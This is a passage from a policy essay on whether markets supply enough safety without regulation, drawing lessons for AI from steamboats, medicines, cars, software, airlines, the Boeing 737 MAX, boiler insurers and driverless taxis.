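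Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making developers pay for harm works well when developers know much more than the regulator and broadly agree with it about the risks. They also mention the danger that large companies will influence the regulator in their own favor.

The test must also reveal the harm, and a test with 10,000 people would almost certainly miss a disaster that strikes one user in a million. In the model, everyone can tell a reassuring result from an uninformative one, and the regulator withdraws a risky system if the result is uninformative. A real regulator may see only that nothing went wrong and approve the system.

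The choice of users matters as well as their number. Releasing a system to carefully selected organizations may reveal faults in it, but will reveal little about how criminals would use it. Slow harms such as dependence may not appear before the regulator has to decide. The model allows short-run effects to differ somewhat from long-run effects, but assumes that they match on average.

If release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues drop the test, and the regulator allows any system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Gans finds that a limited release can still be best in such cases, because the planner decides later whether to extend it to everyone else. His result suits a technology that locks in only the people who use it, such as a tool that a school can't give up, but not published weights, because even a small group could pass copies on to everyone.

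The 2026 model treats the system as given, but developers also decide what to build. In a 2023 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers and society have the same beliefs, that developers choose how much a system differs from existing ones, and that more novel systems are riskier. Requiring approval for release is not enough in this version, because developers still have an incentive to create systems that are too risky. Combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the optimum if testing is cheap, even when the developer can't pay for the largest harms. Testing keeps the most harmful systems off the market, and liability gives developers a reason to build safer ones.

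## Industries in which markets supplied too little safety

American steamboats, medicines, cars and software all reached a mass market before governments wrote strict safety rules for them, so their history shows how much safety customers, courts and competition supplied on their own. It shows which of the five premises did not hold, but not how often markets fail, because all four products became notorious for their failures.

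### Steamboat boilers

From the 1820s, steamboats carried passengers and freight along the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers sometimes exploded. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. The table adds up its yearly figures.

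| Period | Federal law | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until July 1838 | 6 | 67 | 25 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | Weak law of 1838 | 11 | 111 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | Stronger law of 1852 | 6 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 |

Both sides can find support in these figures. The death rate per mile fell by about two thirds between the first period and the second, when the law was weak. But travel grew enough that more people died each year.

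Passengers had no way to tell whether a steamboat's boiler was safe, and the crews could hardly tell either. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler stopped with the engine. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran federally funded experiments, including blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the theory, but few people on the rivers read the institute's report.

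Steamboat captains often owned part of their boats, so some owners risked their own lives, but owners seldom had to pay compensation when others died. The 1838 law made an explosion itself evidence of negligence, yet few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Criminal penalties were also a weak deterrent. According to Mashaw (2008), prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the law's first ten years. Nine ended in convictions, and six of the nine convicted defendants escaped some or all of their penalty. Insurers had stopped covering steamboat explosions by 1842, though they later inspected factory boilers successfully.

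The 1838 law also required inspections, but the owner paid the inspector $5 for each one. A boat passed through many districts, so its captain could look for a lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Factory owners in Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors. Under the strict rule on negligence, a boat owner with nothing to lose would have had less reason than others to leave the business. The federal Commissioner of Patents reported in 1848 that the rule had driven out many good owners and left the business to less responsible ones.

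In 1852 Congress replaced the inspectors' fees with salaries. They now had to test every passenger boat's boilers each year with water at one and a half times the boilers' working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could inspect a boat without notice. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew couldn't tamper with it.

Langlois and colleagues estimate the effect of both laws after allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law made no measurable difference. After the 1852 law, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than expected from the other factors. A separate projection of the earlier trend gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 occurred. At ten deaths per explosion, the difference is more than 800 lives.

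Official figures from 1857 show an even larger improvement, from 1,571 deaths on the western rivers in the five years before the law to 315 in the five years after. But the earlier number came from newspapers, which Mashaw notes reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did in the late 1850s. Halving the earlier number to correct for this still leaves it two and a half times as high as the later one.

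Langlois and colleagues themselves offer the best contrary reading. They argue that steamboats were never out of control, because boilermakers and engineers made them steadily safer through small improvements. Just before 1852, many boats acquired a pump that worked while the boat was docked, stronger boiler heads and better water gauges, so some of the drop after 1852 may be due to the new equipment. They also suggest that federal research on boilers may have saved more lives than federal rules.

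This is good evidence that the unregulated market made progress, but not that it had reached the right level of safety. If a yearly pressure test and a competent engineer could prevent even a third of explosions, owners had been neglecting precautions that were probably worth their cost. Western boat owners supported federal licensing of engineers, which Langlois and colleagues suggest may have solved a prisoner's dilemma by removing the temptation to save money by hiring unqualified ones.

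### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors had for some time safely and successfully treated streptococcal infections with sulfanilamide in tablet or powder form. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and then shipped it across the country (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

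Massengill didn't test whether the medicine was poisonous, and no law required it to. A few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

Patients badly wanted safe medicines, but neither they nor their doctors could tell which ones were safe. One doctor who lost six patients wrote that the drug had come from "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm". The company's good name, which should have helped protect buyers, had made him less careful.

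Massengill didn't say in its first recall telegrams that the medicine could kill. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) insisted on a stronger warning and sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They and other officials recovered more than 97% of the 240 gallons. Less than six gallons had caused all the deaths. The FDA could seize the medicine only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal basis for the seizures.

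The chemist killed himself, but Massengill's owner said he felt no responsibility because, he said, his firm had made the product correctly and met a legitimate demand. The company paid about $26,000 in federal fines, roughly $250 for each death, although families could also sue. It stayed in business for more than thirty years, until a larger company bought it.

The head of the FDA named several other dangerous products of the period, including dinitrophenol, which had killed some users and blinded others and was still doing so. This suggests that the problem went beyond one reckless firm. A defender of the market claim might still point out that other companies had sold sulfanilamide without poisoning anyone, and that a firm that planned ahead would have seen that patient deaths would hurt its business. By the FDA's account, a new drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. It passed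 in 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

### Whether drug regulation went too far

In 1962 Congress went further and required proof that a new drug worked. It also removed the time limit for the FDA's decisions and gave the agency control over clinical trials. The economist Sam Peltzman studied what patients had lost as a result. In the twelve years up to 1962, companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities per year (drugs whose active ingredient had never been sold before). In the next eight years the average was 16.1.

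To find out how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, modeled the number of new drugs *n* in a year as

*n* = *k*(*N*\* − *N*).

*N* is the number of drugs already available, and *N*\* is the number that companies would like to have, which depends mainly on how many prescriptions doctors had recently written. *k* is the share of the gap between the two that companies close in a year, which he estimated at about two thirds. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict that, without the new law, there would have been about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He therefore blamed the law for the whole decline.

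Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and patients saved money by not buying them. Peltzman concluded that these savings were far smaller than the benefits patients lost from drugs that would have worked. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that his method treats everything the model doesn't explain as an effect of regulation. They list other possible causes. Researchers may have made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Safety tests were becoming more elaborate, and companies might have adopted them anyway to avoid lawsuits. The thalidomide disaster of 1961 and 1962, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in Europe, may have made companies and doctors more cautious about new drugs.

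A comparison with Britain answers part of this objection. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but 48% fewer between 1966 and 1971. A worldwide shortage of discoveries should have affected both countries, and thalidomide had done much more damage in Britain. The law therefore probably caused much of the fall. Grabowski and colleagues also reject the FDA's early defense that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. The share of drug sales from recently introduced products fell from 20% to 5.5% in ten years.

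In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) extends the argument to the approval of COVID-19 vaccines, where every month of delay was costly. He adds that people who can't get an approved treatment may turn to untested remedies, so a cautious regulator can expose them to more danger. He also cites a study which found that reforms in 1992 sped up approvals and brought large benefits to patients with little loss of safety.

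These findings are the best evidence in any of the four industries that a government can demand too much. But they concern the 1962 law, and Peltzman's article explicitly leaves out that law's effects on safety. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959, two decades after the 1938 law made safety tests compulsory, so those tests had evidently not stopped innovation. The 1938 law also allowed the FDA to keep thalidomide off the American market.

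### Selling safety in cars

For its 1956 models, Ford advertised a package of safety features called Lifeguard Design. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to crush the driver's chest were standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and Ford soon went back to advertising style and power. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford sales manager, later called the campaign a failure, and the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

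The production figures don't clearly support that lesson. Ford's output fell by about 3%, from about 1.45 million cars for the 1955 model year to 1.41 million for 1956, while Chevrolet's fell by about 8%, from 1.70 million to 1.57 million. Chevrolet was already ahead before the campaign began, and Ford narrowed the gap. More than two in five Ford buyers reportedly ordered the padding, though only about one in seven ordered seat belts. Many customers were willing to pay for safety, but too few to convince Ford that safety was the best way to sell cars.

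Car buyers had little information about safety, since nobody published crash tests of individual models. Manufacturers also paid for few of the injuries in crashes. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker had no duty to design a car to protect people in a collision. Another appeals court rejected this view two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, and most courts followed it.

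Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* and a series of hearings had made car design a public issue. Federal standards soon required seat belts, padded interiors and steering columns that collapse in a crash. The law also made manufacturers tell owners about safety defects.

As with steamboats, the death rate had been falling long before the law, according to the National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues use for comparison.

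| Years | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles at the start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1920s to 1957 | 18.2 to 6.0 | 3.4% |
| 1957 to 1967 | 6.0 to 5.5 | 0.8% |
| 1967 to 1977 | 5.5 to 3.4 | 4.8% |
| 1977 to 1987 | 3.4 to 2.6 | 2.4% |

Road safety had almost stopped improving in the decade before the law and improved fastest in the decade after it. However, the oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour also saved lives in the 1970s, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused the improvement.

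### Whether drivers cancel out the benefits

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that drivers take more risks when they feel better protected. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety devices. But if drivers had 20% more crashes, this would cancel the benefit to people in cars, and about 20% more pedestrians would die, since the devices don't protect pedestrians.

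He again fitted a model to the years before the law and compared its predictions with what happened afterward. He concluded that drivers' behavior had almost completely offset the benefits. Some of his data suggested that the devices had saved people in cars at the expense of pedestrians. This study has the same weakness as his study of drugs, because anything else that made roads more dangerous after 1966 would look like a response to regulation.

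Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, concluded that the devices saved many more lives than were lost to riskier driving. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on how many people wore belts in each state. They found that belts reduced deaths overall, although by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers and found that those with airbags and antilock brakes did not have significantly fewer collisions or injuries.

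The effect probably varies with the device. A driver can feel antilock brakes working and may drive faster because of them, while a collapsible steering column is easy to forget. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. This estimate doesn't settle the argument with Peltzman, because it is based on crashes that took place and doesn't account for any that the technology encouraged.

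### Crash ratings and airbags

In 1979 the federal government began publishing crash-test results for individual car models, which gave buyers a meaningful measure of safety that they had lacked. An official study in 1994 compared the results with real head-on collisions between cars of similar weight. Drivers of cars that had done well in the tests were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of cars that had done badly.

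Manufacturers responded to the tests, but they sometimes improved mainly what was tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced a test in which only the driver's side of the car's front hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

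Airbags are the strongest evidence that the market can supply safety in the car industry. General Motors offered them as an option on some large cars in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000, a small fraction of what it had planned. By about 1990 Chrysler was making them standard and advertising them. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, found that buyers had become willing to pay enough to cover the cost as they learned from experience of crashes what airbags could do. This suggests that demand was weak in the 1970s partly because buyers didn't yet know this.

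Regulation helped, though, because from the 1987 model year manufacturers had to start fitting either airbags or automatic seat belts. The fifteen-year wait for customers to learn about airbags also led to deaths.

People who buy safety for themselves can make others less safe. A driver who buys a large vehicle for protection, for example, can endanger pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase. White (2004), in *The Arms Race on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes happen to other people. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022, though heavier vehicles are only one of several possible causes.

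### Why software companies ship first and patch later

The security engineer Ross Anderson explained in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) why selling insecure software could be profitable. A program becomes more useful as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive, so the company that gains an early lead may keep the market. A company also needs others to write programs that work with its own, and strict security makes that harder. Anderson therefore considered it rational for a company to ship a product quickly and get it right by version three, adding security after it had won the market.

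Buyers couldn't tell secure programs from insecure ones, so sellers of secure programs struggled to charge more for them, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Even sellers had limited knowledge of how secure their programs were. Following an example of Anderson's, suppose a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and can expect to find one in 1,000 hours of testing. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 95,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is less than 10%.

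Much of the harm from insecure internet-connected devices falls on people who don't own them. In 2016 criminals took over hundreds of thousands of poorly protected home cameras and routers and used them to attack a company that directs internet traffic, which made Twitter, Netflix and other services unavailable to many people. The devices' owners mostly noticed nothing and had no reason to buy more secure ones.

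Software licenses usually exclude most of the seller's liability to its own customers or limit it to the price of the product. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a builder blamed a fault in a program for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court upheld the license's limit on liability, so the builder could recover no more than it had paid for the software.

Investors react to security failures. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) found a significant loss only when confidential information had leaked. Both studies cover the breached companies, which are usually the software's buyers. Telang and Wattal (2007) studied the sellers and found that they lost about 0.6% of their market value, or $860 million on average, when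 someone disclosed a flaw in their products. The loss was larger if no patch was ready.

A company can't permanently lose $860 million for every flaw, though a penalty that large would seem more than enough to make it careful. A company that lost 0.6% of its value 50 times a year would shrink by a quarter, and Microsoft repairs roughly 1,000 flaws a year while remaining one of the most valuable companies in the world. Studies like these measure a few days of trading around events that made the news, and investors count only losses that they expect to reach the company.

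### The case for patching

In the software industry's defense, customers did eventually force its largest company, Microsoft, to change. After a series of damaging attacks in 2001, Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped work on Windows for about two months to train its programmers and review its code.

The second argument is that shipping early may be efficient, because one patch can fix millions of copies at almost no extra cost. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) presents a model in which companies with larger markets release software earlier and with more bugs, but a monopolist still releases it later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The model fits bugs that annoy the customer, who also gains from having the program sooner, but it applies much less to security holes that criminals use to attack other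 people.

A patch also has to be installed to work. Microsoft patched the flaw used in the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack began. Many organizations hadn't installed the patch, and the attack disrupted 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. Automatic updates solve this problem but can spread a fault to many computers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in the following weeks but had recovered by early 2025. Delta Air Lines claimed losses of about $500 million and sued, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited what it owed.

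In 2026 the law is changing faster in Europe than in the United States. A new European Union directive treats software as a product and makes producers pay, even without proof of negligence, when a defect injures someone or destroys personal property or data. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and sellers can't exclude this liability by contract. It doesn't cover business losses such as Delta's. Since September 2026, the separate Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of its security requirements take effect in December 2027. The US government proposed making careless software companies liable for insecure products in 2023, but Congress has not passed such a law.

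### Which premises failed

The table applies the five premises to each industry before the main change in its rules.

| Premise | Steamboats | Medicines in 1937 | Cars before 1966 | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay for safety | Probably held, since passengers were in danger themselves | Held | Partly failed, and failed for pedestrians | Partly failed, and failed for strangers |
| Buyers can observe it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
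| The cost of harm returns to the seller | Failed, because victims rarely sued and many owners couldn't pay | Mostly failed | Mostly failed, because courts rarely blamed the design | Mostly failed, because of licenses and harm to strangers |
| Competition does not reward haste | Partly failed, because crews kept up steam to save time | Unclear | Mostly held | Failed |
| Mistakes can be corrected after release | Partly held, over decades | Partly held, through a government recall | Partly held, but slowly | Partly held, where users install repairs |

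The most consistent problem was that buyers could not observe how safe a product was, even where they were risking their own lives and would surely have paid for protection. Almost as often, sellers did not have to pay for the harm they caused, but the reason differed in each industry, so no single legal reform would have fixed all four industries. Rushing to market mattered most in software, where an early lead could decide which company dominated the market for years.

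## Industries in which safety paid

Airlines, boiler insurers and the leading driverless taxi company have all done well in business while making their products much safer. They are the best historical evidence for the market claim, although, like the four failures, they are not a random sample. How much of the improvement was due to the market depends on the safety rules already in force.

### Airlines

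Airline passengers have more reason than most customers to punish an unsafe company. Crashes make headlines, and Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a survey of 30 common risks in which people dreaded commercial flying more than handguns or motorcycles.

An airline would take some care even if its passengers knew nothing about safety, because it bears part of the cost of a crash. If a crash costs it $500 million, for example, a maintenance check that costs $50 per flight pays for itself when it prevents at least one crash per 10 million flights.

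Airlines have reason to spend more on safety than this only if customers will pay for it. In theory, two airlines could both earn more by offering different levels of safety at different prices, because they would compete less on price. But statisticians usually can't distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region. Savage thinks passengers can probably recognize a notoriously bad airline but can't rank the others, so an airline that was safer than its main rivals couldn't charge more for it. Minimum standards also narrow the range of safety levels that airlines can offer.

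*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand for airlines after accidents with the demand expected without them. It found little or no effect before the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterward. Savage summarizes the loss as 10% to 15% of one month's traffic. A study in Taiwan found a larger drop, about 22% a month for two and a half months, and rival airlines temporarily lost 5% of their traffic too. A crash can therefore hurt careful airlines, which gives the whole industry a reason to support common standards.

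Investors also react, but not by much. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline's market value fell significantly after an accident, although the loss was small compared with the total cost to society. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage put the average loss at $4.5 million. If a crash killed 100 people and each death counted as a loss of $2 million, the shareholders' loss would be about 2% of the social cost. That figure understates the airline's incentive, because insurance pays most of the direct costs and a bad record may raise its premiums.

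Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found a significant fall in airlines' share prices only after crashes that were the airline's fault. Defenders of the market claim would hope for this result, since the penalty falls on carelessness rather than bad luck. Manufacturers lose value too. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that they lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, and that regulation and lawsuits couldn't explain the whole loss. But Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attribute the movements in airline shares to short-term trading and doubt that these movements directly motivate airlines to be safer.

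Accident rates are more direct evidence. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She modeled each airline's expected accident rate per departure using its operating margin in the previous year, the length of its flights and other conditions. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

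The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which makes it unlikely that good management explains both the high profits and the safe flights. The link seemed strongest among small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, which are hazards that don't end in an accident. Unsafe airlines may report a smaller share of their incidents, but that would tend to hide the link.

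Profits pay for maintenance and training. They also give an airline something to lose if it damages its reputation, as in Klein and Leffler's model. Competition could therefore make small airlines more dangerous by eroding their profits. Yet Rose's data show no increase in accident risk after deregulation, when price competition became much stronger.

Deregulation left the safety rules in place. Throughout the period, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved aircraft designs, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance, and from 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board investigated crashes and published their causes. Rose notes that market incentives alone determine an airline's safety spending only if the airline wants to exceed the FAA's standards. Aviation is therefore good evidence that competition and safety can coexist under strict rules, but much weaker evidence of what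 airlines would do without them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account of the causes is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation.

Competition shaped the 737 MAX from the start. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, promising airlines up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small airplane rather than put new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing then decided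 to put new engines on the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

The larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing engineers raised concerns about this and about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.

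Boeing didn't tell airline pilots about MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the 737 MAX. A central aim of the 737 MAX program was to spare pilots simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Demand from the airlines worked against safety, because they wanted a cheap transition to the new model and had no way of knowing what the transition left out.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not report them to the FAA. On other safety questions, FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. After the first crash, a draft FAA review concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The disaster is therefore as much a failure of regulation as of the market.

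Investors gave no warning either. Boeing's shares stood at $383 a few weeks before the first crash and at $440 nine days before the second. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the 737 MAX crashes at almost $19 billion, or about $55 million for each death. US agencies at the time valued preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so by that measure Boeing bore more than the full cost of the harm. Boeing earned an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each 737 MAX, so its loss equaled the profit on more than 1,200 aircraft. It then reported a loss every year until 2024, though the pandemic and other manufacturing faults contributed.

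With a penalty that large, even a small reduction in the risk would have justified using the second sensor. Boeing's managers seem to have misjudged the risk, an error that liability can't correct. Much of the penalty arose because governments grounded the aircraft. Airlines kept ordering it after it returned to service, partly because they had only one other large supplier.

### Boiler inspectors and electrical labels

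Factory boilers are a stronger case for the market, because private inspection began when there was very little regulation. Engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. The company sold insurance with regular inspections, and it usually spent more of its premiums on inspecting boilers than on paying claims.

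An example shows why this was profitable. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a one in 500 chance of exploding in a given year, and pays $20,000 per explosion. It expects to pay $400,000 a year for 20 explosions. If it spends $20 a year inspecting each boiler and this prevents three quarters of the explosions, it pays $200,000 for inspections and $100,000 in claims. The insurer saves $100,000 a year and can offer lower premiums than a rival that doesn't inspect.

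Inspection also protected people whom the insurer had little financial reason to protect. Before the workers' compensation laws of the 1910s, injured workers often recovered nothing, so the largest insured loss was usually the factory. But an explosion that wrecked the factory also killed the people in it, so preventing explosions protected the workers too. With AI, harm to strangers is often separate from harm to the customer, so an insurer that protects the customer may do nothing for anyone else.

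Owners could decline both the insurance and the inspection, and many did. By one often-quoted count, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The boiler had a crack between two overlapping plates, where an inspector couldn't see it. Massachusetts responded with rules for building boilers, and mechanical engineers soon wrote a national code that other states adopted. Many states now require inspections but let insurers carry them out.

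Insurers also paid for the first tests of electrical products. In 1894 William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Fire insurers funded it because they paid for the fires that bad equipment caused. From 1906 the laboratory let manufacturers put its label on approved products and sent inspectors to their factories.

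The label let buyers judge at a glance what they couldn't have learned by using the product. Manufacturers later paid for the tests themselves, which created the same conflict of interest that pollution auditors in Gujarat had. But insurers still paid for fires and could stop trusting a label if approved products kept burning. Many cities and states also adopted electrical codes that call for approved equipment, so the label became partly a legal requirement.

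Boiler and fire insurers succeeded because their losses were frequent enough to learn from. An insurer with 10,000 boilers would learn within a year or two whether its inspections worked. An insurer with only ten would probably see no explosion for a decade, whether it inspected them (a 95% chance) or not (82%), so it couldn't tell if its inspectors were any good. An insurer of frontier AI developers also has only about ten customers, which is one reason insurers are cautious about AI.

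### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the nearest comparison to general-purpose AI, because their software learns from data and operates around people who never agreed to use it. The US government doesn't approve driving software in advance, but it can force a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. California requires permits from two state agencies. Arizona and Texas required much less when companies began operating there.

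In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one. The backup driver was looking at her phone. Uber stopped its tests, Arizona suspended its permission to test within days, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family that month.

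Investors were forgiving, and a year later Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber gave up the unit in December 2020, when the pandemic had hurt its main business and self-driving development was still expensive and far from complete.

In October 2023 another driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The fines came to only about $2 million, but Cruise had lost its most important market. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024,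 after spending more than $10 billion, and blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, spent more than a decade on development before it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company made these comparisons itself, but it publishes the underlying data. It would need more miles to show the same for deaths, which are much rarer.

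A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars led to two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have led to about 26. Claims are a useful measure because they include harm to other road users and depend less on what a company chooses to report.

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district reported more cases after an early fix, and Waymo recalled the software that December. Nobody had been hurt, and one update could reach the whole fleet, so this was the kind of mistake a company can safely correct after release.

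Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it started to offer some rides without one. In California it still used human drivers in early 2026, because it lacked the permits for a driverless service. Tesla had the descriptions of its early taxi crashes redacted from federal records as confidential, which made its safety harder to compare with Waymo's.

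| Company | Customers | Investors | Permit authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | No visible boycott of its ordinary rides | Put in $1 billion a year after the crash | Arizona suspended testing within days |
| Cruise | Had little time to react before the service stopped | General Motors ended funding 14 months after the crash | California suspended its permits within weeks |
| Waymo | Paid about 30% to 40% more than for Uber or Lyft in San Francisco in 2025 | Put in $16 billion in early 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion | California let it expand, and federal officials investigated the school bus cases |
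| Tesla | Used a small service with low fares | Raised the share price by 8% on the first trading day after the launch | Texas required no state permit at first |

Permit authorities did the most to punish unsafe companies, and investors did the most to reward Waymo. Waymo's riders paid more, but they may have been paying for privacy or novelty as well as safety. Investors rewarded Tesla's launch before anyone could know how safe the service was.

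Courts can also make a company pay for harm to strangers. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its driver-assistance system killed a young woman standing by the road. The victim of a car crash can usually identify the car, but someone defrauded with the help of AI may never learn which model was involved.

### The cost of waiting

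Caution can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the earlier release saved more lives in every scenario, and in many scenarios it saved more than half a million.

Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving, and driverless cars did a quarter of it instead. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 1,000 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save 9,000. Suppose also that developers would need ten years to reach 90% without releasing anything, but only five if they could learn from cars on the road. Releasing the 10% safer cars at the start would then save 50,000 more lives over the decade than waiting. If release didn't speed up progress at all, it would save 10,000.

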